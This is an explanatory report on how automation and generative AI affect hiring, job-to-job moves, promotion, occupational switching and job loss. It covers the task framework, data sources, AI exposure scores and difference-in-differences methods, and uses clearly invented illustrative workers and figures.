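# How automation and AI affect job switching, promotion and career mobility

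## The steps of a career and how automation can change them

Career mobility is the movement of workers between employers, ranks and kinds of work over a working life. Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do, and artificial intelligence (AI) is its newest form. Economists have long studied whether automation destroys jobs. There is less research on how it affects people who mostly stay in work: whether employers hire them, whether they get better offers, how soon they move up, and what else they can do if their line of work shrinks. These outcomes can change a lot even in a year when layoffs do not rise.

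### Five steps

Ruth, an invented worker, becomes an accounts clerk at 21 at a firm that sells building supplies. She matches suppliers' invoices to orders, enters payments, chases late payers and answers the phone when a figure looks wrong. Her arrival counts as a *hire*, an addition to an employer's payroll. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), a monthly count of people joining and leaving payrolls, hires also include staff called back after a layoff of more than seven days and staff who transfer from another of the firm's sites.

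Four years later, a trucking company offers Ruth more money. She leaves her old job on a Friday and starts the new one the following Monday. This is a *job-to-job transition*, a move to a new employer with little or no time out of work, though studies differ in how long a gap they allow. The official count does not list these moves separately, but records each one twice, as a quit at the old firm and a hire at the new one.

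At 29, Ruth becomes a senior accounts clerk and checks the work of two juniors. A *promotion* is a move to a higher seniority level, or rank, within the same employer, unless a study defines it otherwise. The Bureau doesn't count promotions within a workplace as hires, or posts open only to internal candidates as job openings, so the best-known statistics on labor turnover don't measure promotion. Researchers usually have to infer it from the job titles on résumés.

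A bookkeeper who starts training her company's staff on its payroll system at 35 has made an *occupational switch*, a change in the kind of work a person does, with or without a change of employer. Economists count the switch as an *upward move* if typical pay in the new occupation is higher than in the old one by a stated margin.

When Ruth is 43, the company closes her office and her job ends. This is a *separation*, which means any end of a worker's job with an employer, whether by quitting, dismissal or retirement. *Job loss*, the last of the five steps, is a separation that the employer decides on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 5.1 million separations in July 2026, most of them quits (3.1 million), with another 1.7 million layoffs and discharges.

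Economists call these five things flows because each is a count of events over a month or a year, whereas employment is a stock, a count of people at one moment.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

An accounts clerk might do a dozen different tasks in a day, and software may be good at four of them. Economists therefore study automation task by task instead of asking whether software can replace the clerk. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews this task framework. In its usual version, the firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. The tasks also depend on one another. A car needs both a welded chassis and brakes, and doing more of one task does not make up for skipping the other.

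Suppose Ruth costs her employer $30 an hour and matches 20 invoices in that time, so each match costs $1.50. More generally, the labor cost per unit of a task is *w/a*, where *w* is the worker's hourly cost and *a* is the number of units she completes in an hour. A machine takes over the task once its cost per unit is lower than that. This can happen because Ruth's wage rises or because the software gets cheaper. Ruth may still handle phone calls from angry suppliers for years after the matching is automated.

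How demand for clerks changes after that depends on three effects. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) tried to separate these effects using industry data.

The *displacement effect* is the direct one: a machine does the task, so the firm needs less labor for it.

The *productivity effect* works through prices. Automation makes the output cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more of the work that people still do. Tools that only speed Ruth up at tasks she keeps have a similar effect. If software removes a third of the clerk's time on each invoice, the firm must process 50% more invoices before it needs as many clerk-hours as before. Customers often don't buy nearly enough to generate that many invoices. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces hardly lowers prices, a case that economists call "so-so automation". Customers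 may also spend their savings on something else. A household that saves money on a fridge may well spend it on health care instead of a second fridge. The extra job then appears in a different industry, and somebody has to change occupation to get it.

The *new-task effect*, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is the creation of new work that people do better than machines. Common examples are developing apps and piloting drones. In Ruth's office, it might be investigating payments that the software flags as suspicious. The three effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

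The effect of automation also depends on which tasks it removes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two occupations that office computers changed heavily. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, computers took over many of the accounting clerks' tasks between 1980 and 2018, starting with the simpler ones, so the remaining job required more expertise. In the model in *Expertise*, by the same two economists, automation that lowers the expertise a job requires cuts its pay but lets less expert people in, while automation that raises the requirement increases pay but keeps less expert people out. Two occupations cannot prove this, and online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work in those decades, but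 the comparison illustrates how a job can become better paid and harder to get at the same time.

### From the three effects to the five steps

Any of the three effects can increase or decrease any of the five flows. The table gives one plausible route in each direction, using clerks like Ruth as the example. All of these routes are possible in theory, and we can learn which ones dominate only from evidence.

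| Step | Displacement | Productivity | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Down: the firm needs fewer clerks. Up: the simplified job suits people without training. | Up: more orders mean more staff. Down: each clerk handles more and orders barely grow. | Up: posts appear that did not exist. Down: the firm gives the new work to current staff and stops recruiting. |
| Changing employer | Down: rival firms have fewer openings. Up: clerks leave before the cuts come. | Up: growing firms poach. Down: a thriving employer pays enough to keep people. | Up: other firms bid for a scarce new skill. Down: the skill fits only one firm's system. |
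| Promotion | Down: fewer juniors need fewer supervisors. Up: what remains of the job counts as senior work. | Up: growth creates new teams to lead. Down: one supervisor with better tools covers two teams. | Up: checking the software's output becomes a higher rank. Down: outsiders with the new skill take the senior posts. |
| Changing occupation | Up: clerks leave a shrinking trade. Down: the neighboring occupations are shrinking too. | Up: demand grows in other industries and draws people over. Down: better pay makes staying worthwhile. | Up: there is a new occupation to enter. Down: the new tasks become part of the old job. |
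| Job loss | Up: the firm lays clerks off. Down: the firm shrinks by not replacing leavers, and has fewer new recruits to dismiss. | Down: strong demand keeps posts open. Up: competitors without the technology lose customers and cut staff. | Down: the firm moves clerks to the new work. Up: clerks who cannot learn it lose their place. |

Some of these routes affect one another. Ruth got her senior post because somebody above her left, so anything that keeps senior people in their jobs slows promotion for everyone below them. If software takes over the tasks on which beginners learned the trade, fewer people will be ready for senior posts later.

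The task framework is weak at describing the moves between jobs that make up a career. Its basic form compares the economy before a new technology with the economy after everything has settled. It assumes full employment throughout, so a displaced clerk moves straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that this leaves out spells of unemployment, skills that do not match the vacancies, and wages that do not fall easily. Newer models add networks of occupations with similar skills to trace who can move where. Still, the theory mostly describes the economy before and after the change, rather than workers' moves during it.

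### Why employment can stay flat while careers change

Imagine a region with 1,000 accounts clerks at many employers. The table shows one year before its firms adopt new accounting software and one year after. All the numbers are invented.

| In one year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who move from one employer to another | 120 | 80 |
| Newcomers from school, unemployment or other occupations | 80 | 60 |
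| **Total hires** | **200** | **140** |
| Clerks who move from one employer to another | 120 | 80 |
| Clerks who lose their job | 30 | 30 |
| Clerks who leave for another occupation | 30 | 10 |
| Clerks who retire | 20 | 20 |
| **Total separations** | **200** | **140** |
| Clerks in work at the end of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Hires and separations each fall by 60, but employment does not change and no more clerks lose their jobs than before. Each job-to-job transition counts as one hire and one separation, so 40 fewer transitions reduce both totals by 40. Both totals fall by another 20 because 20 fewer clerks leave the occupation and employers do not have to replace them.

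Newcomers now face a quarter fewer openings, and a clerk who wants a raise from a rival firm is a third less likely to get one. Once the new pattern settles, the average job lasts about seven years (1,000/140) instead of five. Promotions also fall, from 20 a year to 14, if 100 of the posts are senior, senior clerks leave their posts at the same rate as everyone else, and firms fill every senior vacancy by promotion.

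Real flows are large enough for this to happen nationally. American employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Professional and business services, a sector that includes accounting, law and consulting firms, had 1,047,000 hires and 1,059,000 separations in July 2025. The preliminary figures for July 2026 were 900,000 and 901,000. Both flows had dropped by about 150,000, but employment in the sector changed little in either month. These are single months in a volatile series, and nothing in them points to AI as the cause. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that by October finance and professional services were leading a rise in job openings, although the national rates of hiring and layoffs held steady.

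*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026), provides better evidence that AI may be involved. They sorted American workers by AI exposure (how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up) and by AI adoption (actual use, as indicated by job advertisements). Since the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rates of finding a job and of switching jobs have fallen more for workers high on both measures than for others. Rates of job loss have hardly diverged. Highly exposed workers have also become more likely to change what they do within the same job, as one would expect if firms are rearranging tasks among existing staff. Ahn and Carollo acknowledge that uncertainty about the wider economy may account for part of the weak hiring, and they see recent signs of recovery.

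Surveys of employers can easily miss these changes. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm. They may be right about headcount, but an employer in the invented region would give the same answer.

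### Robots and generative AI

Most of the research concerns industrial robots and generative AI. Industrial robots are programmable machines, typically jointed arms, that weld, paint, lift and assemble. They existed before the 1990s, but the studies mostly follow their spread through factories, especially car plants, from that decade on. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

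Robots and generative AI differ first in the tasks they can automate. Robots, like the office software of the 1980s, are good at routine tasks, which somebody can write down as explicit rules. Generative AI picks up implicit rules from enormous quantities of examples, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain extends automation to mental work that earlier machines could not do. Old accounting software could add up Ruth's ledger, while a chatbot can draft her letter to a late payer and suggest why two figures don't match. The two technologies also affect different people. Robots arrived among production workers, whereas AI exposure scores tend to be highest in well-paid occupations.

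In May 2026, 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, though for only 6.3% of all working hours, according to a national survey reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). In a European Central Bank survey, 44% of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). Current systems can analyze data, write reports and software, and handle customer inquiries that used to go to human agents.

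Workplaces also adopt the two technologies differently. A robot is a large purchase for a single plant, so management makes the decision and it affects everyone on the line. An office worker can start using a chatbot on her own, even if the person at the next desk doesn't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe American use as "widespread but shallow". Four out of five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six is above 70%, and no single task reaches that level. Exposure scores are misleading for some jobs, including clerical work, where they predict more use than the survey finds. Ruth's old occupation would rank high on most lists of exposed jobs, but many of the people in it hardly use the technology. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technology skills and rules on compliance and data privacy may hold clerks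 back.

Economists have had three decades to follow workers whose factories installed robots, long enough to see where many of them ended up. They have had four years to study the effects of generative AI, which is enough to observe hiring and job switching but only a small part of anyone's career.

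## How studies measure job switching, promotion and AI use

Nobody keeps a complete record of American careers, so researchers piece them together from interviews, payroll files and online résumés, each of which misses some of the five steps. Whether researchers count Ruth as having changed jobs, switched occupation or won a promotion can depend as much on the source they use as on what she did.

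### Household surveys

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. They question each household for four months in a row, then for four more after an eight-month break, so researchers can compare a person's answers from one month to the next. The survey covers cooks and carpenters as well as accountants, and it includes people out of work, who disappear from employers' records. But it samples addresses, so anyone who moves house for a new job drops out, and it does not measure seniority.

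The monthly survey is weakest at measuring occupation. The supplement to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a study of moves out of exposed occupations, explains how the survey can record switches that never happened. In the first and fifth interviews, the respondent describes the job and a trained coder picks an occupation code. In the other months, the old code is kept only if the worker has the same employer and duties and accepts last month's description. Otherwise, a coder codes the job again. One member of a household often answers for the others. Suppose Ruth's husband says in March that she does "office work", and in April Ruth answers for herself and says she does bookkeeping. The coder moves her from general office clerks to bookkeeping clerks, and the survey records a change of occupation even though her job is the same.

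Small errors like this greatly distort measures of occupation switching because real switches are rare. If 20 of 1,000 clerks change occupation and coders misfile 3% of the other 980, the data will include 29 false switches, more than half of the total. The same errors would barely change a count of clerks, because people wrongly coded out of the occupation roughly cancel out people wrongly coded into it.

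To avoid this problem, the study uses the CPS's annual supplement, for which interviewers survey people between February and April. They ask whether the person's current job is the same as the longest one held in the previous calendar year, and they collect details of the old job only if it isn't. People who stayed in the same job are therefore unlikely to be recorded as switching. But the question misses people who make a single switch between the spring interviews and the end of June. Someone who changes occupation in May, for example, spends most of the year in the new one, so by the next spring their current job is also the previous year's longest job. The study's criticisms of the monthly data come from a 2013 paper by Kambourov and Manovskii, whose title also includes the March survey in its "cautionary note".

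### Registers and payroll records

Denmark and Sweden have national registers that link workers to their employers. These registers show who worked where without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't record AI use. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) mentions two ways to fill this gap. Humlum and Vestergaard linked large surveys about chatbots to Danish employment records, and Lodefalk and colleagues combined Swedish registers with job advertisements. Both studies cover small countries whose labor markets differ from the American one.

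Payroll companies hold similar records for part of the American workforce. In *Today at Work*, Hanowell explains how researchers at ADP, which runs pay and personnel systems for other firms, used its records to study promotion. They dated an employee's first promotion to the first month in which her managerial level was higher than in the month before. The levels depend mainly on who reports to whom. When Ruth became a senior accounts clerk, her better title and higher pay would not have counted as a promotion unless the two juniors whose work she checked had also become her direct reports.

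Payroll files record dates and pay well, but they are less informative about where people go. A worker who leaves for a firm outside ADP's system looks the same as one who retires. Hanowell counts a termination at the recorded end date or, if that is missing, at the start of at least three months of unpaid inactivity, so a long unpaid leave can be counted as a departure. The sample is also unusual, with 1.25 million employees at 381 employers that each have at least 1,000 staff. All the employees were hired since January 2019, and many work in leisure and hospitality. About 13% left in an average month, far more than in the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used a different ADP sample to study young employees, so these biases may not apply to it.

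### Online résumés

Résumés are the usual source on promotion because people tend to list every title they have held. Revelio Labs, a data company, turns LinkedIn profiles into job histories. Hosseini and Lichtinger used 161 million positions from these histories, at 281,000 American firms. Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, gathers résumés from nearly 3,000 job boards. *Career Values for Labor Markets* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used 19 million of these résumés to study careers in areas where factories installed robots.

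Profiles give job titles but not ranks, so Revelio infers the rank. Its algorithm averages three scores, one based on the current title, firm and industry, one on the person's work history and one on age. It then sorts positions into seven levels, from entry level to senior executive. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a promotion when someone starts a new position after holding a lower-ranked one at the same firm. They class everyone from the third level, "associate", upwards as senior. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses the same seven levels but classes associates and managers as mid-level and leaves out the top executives.

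The meaning of job titles can also change over time. If firms start calling their assistants "associates", the data will show fewer juniors even though nobody's work has changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for this by tracking title words and years of experience at firms that did and did not adopt AI. They found no meaningful difference in title words, and the experience of senior staff diverged too slightly to explain their main results. Age is harder to account for, since two people with the same title can be assigned different seniority levels because one is older.

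Résumé data over-represent white-collar workers. Petrova and colleagues found too many people in finance, marketing, IT, engineering and management, and too few in construction, transport, hotels and tourism. LinkedIn data are skewed the same way. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that this skew hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, which makes before-and-after comparisons more reliable but doesn't extend the results to people without a profile. Weighting can correct the share of cooks in a sample, but it can't show whether cooks who post résumés online are more likely than other cooks to be trying to leave the occupation.

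Some people are slow to update their job histories, so any extract will show too few moves in its last few months, which looks just like a fall in job switching. Someone who changed jobs in April may not add the new job until autumn, and until then she appears to be still at the old firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger first downloaded their data in May 2025 and downloaded the positions again in April 2026 to include late updates. A comparison between exposed and less exposed workers is still valid if both groups are equally slow to update, but that is hard to check. Some people also stretch their dates to hide a gap, which makes a spell of unemployment look like a direct move between jobs.

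Pay in these data is largely an estimate. Revelio predicts a starting wage from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and the Current Population Survey, together with the job's title, firm, location and rank, so an apparent raise on promotion may mostly reflect the new title.

### One career under three definitions

Omar, another invented worker, is a payroll clerk at a hotel group until March 31, 2025. He looks for work for seven weeks and starts as an accounts clerk at a hospital on May 20. The table shows how three rules would code this period.

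| Source and rule | Change of employer | Change of occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé data: a new job within 90 days | One job-to-job transition | One switch, from payroll clerk to accounts clerk |
| Monthly CPS: a new employer by next month's interview | No job-to-job transition. Omar becomes unemployed and later finds a job | No switch between one month's job and the next, because he had no job in April |
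| Annual CPS supplement: current job against last year's longest | None | None. The hospital job was the longest in 2025 and he still has it in spring 2026 |

Azar and colleagues use the 90-day rule. If no new position appears within 90 days, they record a move to "persistent non-employment", even if the person starts work on day 91. The choice of rule can change a study's conclusion. If AI lengthened the typical gap between jobs from three weeks to seven, the monthly survey would show fewer job-to-job transitions, but a count with a 90-day limit would stay the same.

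In October 2026 the hospital makes Omar a senior accounts clerk, with a 3% raise and nobody reporting to him. This counts as a promotion in a study that uses job titles, but not in one that uses ADP's reporting lines or looks for raises of 5% or more. Revelio's data will show a promotion if he updates his profile and the algorithm gives the new title a higher level.

Whether a move counts as upward also depends on a threshold. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* counts a change of occupation as upward if median pay in the new occupation is at least 5% higher. Petrova and colleagues require 10%, but they compare average pay in a person's occupation and state at two dates, whether or not the person changed occupation. If average real pay for clerks in Ohio rises by 10%, everyone who remained a clerk in Ohio counts as having moved up. Neither measure uses the person's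 own salary.

### How exposure scores work

Studies of generative AI also need to know whose work the technology could do. Most use the scores that Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, first released in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of about 900 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. The rubric labels a task E1 if a chatbot could do this on its own, E2 if it would need additional software, such as a link to the company's own records, and E0 if neither would help. (Some versions have a separate label, E3, for tasks that depend on reading images.)

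In the usual version of the score, called beta, an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as ½ and an E0 task as 0. The occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks:

exposure = sum of (task's weight × task's score)

Suppose Ruth's first job had four equally important tasks. A chatbot can draft letters to late payers by itself, so that task scores 1. Matching invoices and entering payments would take software with access to the firm's accounts, so they score ½ each. Walking to the warehouse to check a delivery is unexposed and scores 0. Her occupation's score is the average, (1 + ½ + ½ + 0)/4 = 0.5. It would be 0.25 if only the task the chatbot can do by itself counted, and 0.75 if the tasks that need the software counted in full.

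Giving half credit to tasks that need extra software is a convention. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven recent models rate almost 19,000 combinations of task and occupation, and most of the disagreement with the 2023 scores was over these tasks. With the usual half credit, the version of their index adjusted to actual use counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did, but with no credit it counted more. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the question is how much credit to give software that does not exist yet.

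The studies differ in how they separate high exposure from low. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* gives software full weight and calls any occupation above 0.5 highly exposed. Hosseini and Lichtinger use beta and count the top quarter of positions as exposed. In the office industries that Azar and colleagues study, a quarter of employment has a score above 0.576, so an occupation scoring 0.55 there would count as highly exposed under a 0.5 cut-off but not under a top-quarter rule. Azar and colleagues use no cut-off and instead compare the 10th percentile of exposure with the 90th.

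The standard scores are also old. They describe what GPT-4 could do in early 2023, and *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one index of the best models' capabilities had since risen by 26%. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that older models score tasks about 0.1 lower, on average, than their successors. To use the scores outside the United States, researchers have to convert them to other occupation codes. Lund and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard could study only Danish occupations that cleanly match an American one, while a British study had to assume which occupations were equivalent.

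### How far the scores agree

Exposure scores depend on which model produces them, even on a single date. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, gave three leading models the same tasks and rubric, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. When they used each model's scores in the same employment study, the estimated effects on individuals varied 2.4-fold. The estimates for counties ranged from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise.

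*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models' ratings of British jobs, using a lower threshold of a 25% time saving. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models agreed much more on how jobs ranked, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The scores are therefore fairly reliable for showing that clerks are more exposed than carpenters, but any estimate of the percentage of workers exposed depends heavily on which model did the rating. Henseke and colleagues also found that two versions of a model from the same company can disagree as much as models from different companies.

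Estimates can depend on which model scores the occupations, even when the models rank them similarly. In the same study, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to other pay after 2022 whichever model supplied the scores. But for job vacancies, after adjusting for remote work, seven models' scores gave a significant increase and two gave a small decrease. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) found more consistent results across three models. Each scored between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks as zero, and the index's broad relationship with older measures held for all three, though the levels still differed.

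According to Lund and colleagues, models' results differ most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. This complicates research on promotion, because many promotions are into supervisory jobs.

Other scores are built differently. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven scores. For one, Felten and colleagues surveyed 2,000 online workers about which of 52 human abilities AI applications could be used for. Webb's score measures how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of task descriptions. Rai (2026) found that Webb's score has almost no correlation with either Felten's (0.03) or Eloundou's (−0.03). In Rai's analysis, scores based on human or machine judgments largely capture how much of an occupation is mental work. Anything else that has affected desk jobs since 2022, including higher interest rates and changes in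 remote work, could therefore look like an effect of AI. Webb's score doesn't have this problem, but nobody has shown that it measures exposure to chatbots.

### Evidence that someone uses AI

Exposure scores can overstate AI use, as they do for clerical workers, so some studies also measure adoption. Most of these measures come from job advertisements, surveys and the logs of AI companies.

Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 in which the employer wanted someone to bring generative AI into its operations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment. As a check, the researchers looked at how workers describe their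 own jobs on LinkedIn, and found that mentions of generative AI rose much faster at adopters than at other firms after 2022.

This method misses firms whose staff use chatbots but which haven't hired AI specialists. These firms are then in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect of adoption too small. The method also counts as adopters some consultancies that install AI for clients, although they probably use it themselves. The date of adoption is uncertain too, since a firm may start using AI a year before it advertises or a year after.

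Ahn and Carollo measure adoption as the share of each industry's job advertisements that Lightcast tags with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" skills. They chose industries over occupations because AI often replaces different workers from those who install it. For example, a firm may hire software engineers to build a chatbot that replaces customer service staff. Some tagged advertisements may only warn applicants that AI will help screen them, but the measure agrees well with a Census Bureau survey in which firms report whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Measuring exposure and adoption separately also distinguishes groups that a single score could not. Hospital nurses, for instance, have fairly high exposure in an industry with low adoption, while assemblers in car plants have the reverse.

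Usage logs seem more direct because they record what people ask an AI system to do, but scores built from them can also depend on estimates of AI exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory, at the AI company Anthropic, matched conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task gets a positive score only if it appears at least 100 times in the sample and has an Eloundou score of at least 0.5. The score then depends on how much Claude does the task itself rather than assisting with it. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 therefore scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) does not accept such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption.

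Logs also reflect who the customers are. A lawyer who relies on a specialist legal tool, for example, does not appear in Claude's logs. In *Who Uses AI*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the usage data for an employment study, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business products gave effects in opposite directions.

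Worker profiles and spending records also give only partial evidence of AI use. Azar and colleagues count workers who list generative AI skills on their profiles, but they treat the count as a rough sign that the skills are spreading, not as a measure of use. Spending records show which firms pay for AI tools, but not who uses them or how many employees rely on free versions.

### Comparing groups before and after

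Once they have a measure of exposure or adoption, most researchers use *difference-in-differences*, which compares how an outcome changed in an affected group with how it changed in a less affected one. The invented numbers below are average staff per firm before and after some of the firms adopt AI.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors, adopting firms | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Juniors, other firms | 100 | 98 | −2 |
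| Seniors, adopting firms | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| Seniors, other firms | 100 | 101 | +1 |

Adopting firms lost eight juniors each, while firms without AI lost two, perhaps because the economy slowed. The difference-in-differences estimate for juniors is −8 − (−2) = −6. It equals the effect of adoption on adopting firms only if they too would have lost two juniors without AI, and if their adoption didn't affect the other firms. Economists call the first condition *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption. Sometimes the groups had already diverged. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives one example, and Henseke and colleagues found that the relative fall in British pay had also begun before ChatGPT. Even if earlier trends were similar, a shock that arrives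 at the same time as the technology can hit one group harder.

A *triple difference* also compares juniors with seniors. Seniors at adopting firms did better than seniors elsewhere by 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate for juniors relative to seniors is −6 − 2 = −8. This removes anything that affects all staff at adopting firms equally, such as a surge in orders. But it can overstate how many juniors each firm lost because of AI. If AI itself created the two extra senior posts, the loss of juniors is still six, and the other two in the estimate come from the seniors' gain.

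An *event study* makes a separate estimate for each period around an event, rather than a single before-and-after comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger line up firms by the quarter of their first AI advertisement and follow the gap between adopters and other firms for eight quarters on each side. If the gap opens well before the advertisement, it probably has another cause, or the firms were already using AI. Their simpler difference-in-differences ignores the date of the first advertisement, so a firm that first advertised in 2025 counts as an adopter from 2015 onward. The event study is therefore the more direct test of what follows adoption, provided the dates are roughly right.

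Researchers who measure exposure to AI instead of adoption also compare occupations. Azar and colleagues fix each group's exposure at its level on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Otherwise, a firm that replaced its most exposed clerks would seem to have become less exposed, and the study would confuse cause and effect.

### Why the comparison cannot give the economy-wide effect

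In the earlier example of invented firms, adopting firms lost eight juniors and the others lost two. If there are equal numbers of each kind of firm, all three rows below fit those figures exactly.

| Change that would have happened anyway, at either firm | Effect of AI at the adopting firm | Effect of AI at the other firm | Effect of AI on the two firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
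| −5 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | −8 | −2 | −10 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −6 in all three rows. In the top row, AI affects only the firm that adopts it. In the middle row, the other firm hires the three juniors the adopter passed over, so AI moves jobs between firms without reducing their number. In the bottom row, the other firm also cuts back, perhaps because it loses customers to the adopter or expects to automate the work soon.

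The calculation subtracts any change common to both firms, including any part of it that AI caused. Economists call this the *missing intercept problem*, after the regression term that holds the common change. More data of the same kind will not solve it. The same problem affects results about pay. When Azar and colleagues report that wages fell in exposed occupations, they mean relative to less exposed ones, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much comes from losses in one group or gains in the other. To estimate a national figure from differences between groups, researchers need further assumptions about how workers and firms respond to one another. Ahn and Carollo used a theoretical model of mismatch between job seekers and vacancies, and a statistical estimate of long-run trends, to study the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor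 a slump. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since large language models arrived.

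## Getting a first job in an exposed occupation

Ruth could not have changed employer at 25 or won a promotion at 29 if nobody had hired her at 21, when she had no experience. In their first few jobs, people learn much of what later employers pay for. A first job also shows other firms what a beginner can do. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a field experiment in which hiring inexperienced workers produced public information about their ability. The workers benefited because other firms could see this information, but the firm that hired them did not. As a result, firms hire fewer beginners than would be best for everyone. The paper also cites research showing that people who enter the labor market in a bad year can suffer for it long afterwards. If the shortage of openings lasts, fewer people will gain the experience that senior posts require.

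### Payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, produced the best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment. For the August 2026 version, they used monthly ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's beta score and tracked employment by age.

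Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, an index that started at 100 would have reached 110. It actually fell to 89, which is 19% lower:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

The table applies these rates to 1,000 young workers. Of these, 570 start in exposed occupations because those occupations employed about 57% of the age group in 2022.

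| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed occupations had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The 19% is a gap between two groups, not an estimate of jobs lost. Some of the extra workers in less exposed occupations may be people who would otherwise have become clerks or programmers. Suppose such switching caused the whole gap but did not change total youth employment, which was 980. Without the switching, both groups would have shrunk by 2%, and the exposed occupations would have had 559 young workers instead of 507, which makes the loss 9%.

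Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35–49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, so a general collapse in demand for this kind of work can't explain the gap among young workers. Firms did not dismiss more of their young staff either. Since 2022, separation rates have fallen at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. A gap has opened in hiring rates, while base pay has hardly diverged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish work that people hand over to AI from work on which it assists them. Young employment fell more where handing work over was common, by about 10% per standard deviation, but showed no clear relationship with the use of AI for assistance.

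Earlier versions of the study led with a regression estimate that adjusted for shocks to each firm. This estimate was 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. The current version emphasizes the raw shortfall because it requires no modeling choices. The raw shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points. Comparing the earlier 13% headline with the current one would wrongly suggest that it widened by six.

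The firm-adjusted estimates have also become less secure since the authors improved the matching of job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. Under the sample rules of the August 2025 version, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 log points (a log point is roughly 1%) to 5.3, which is not statistically different from zero. The estimated decline in the next most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points.

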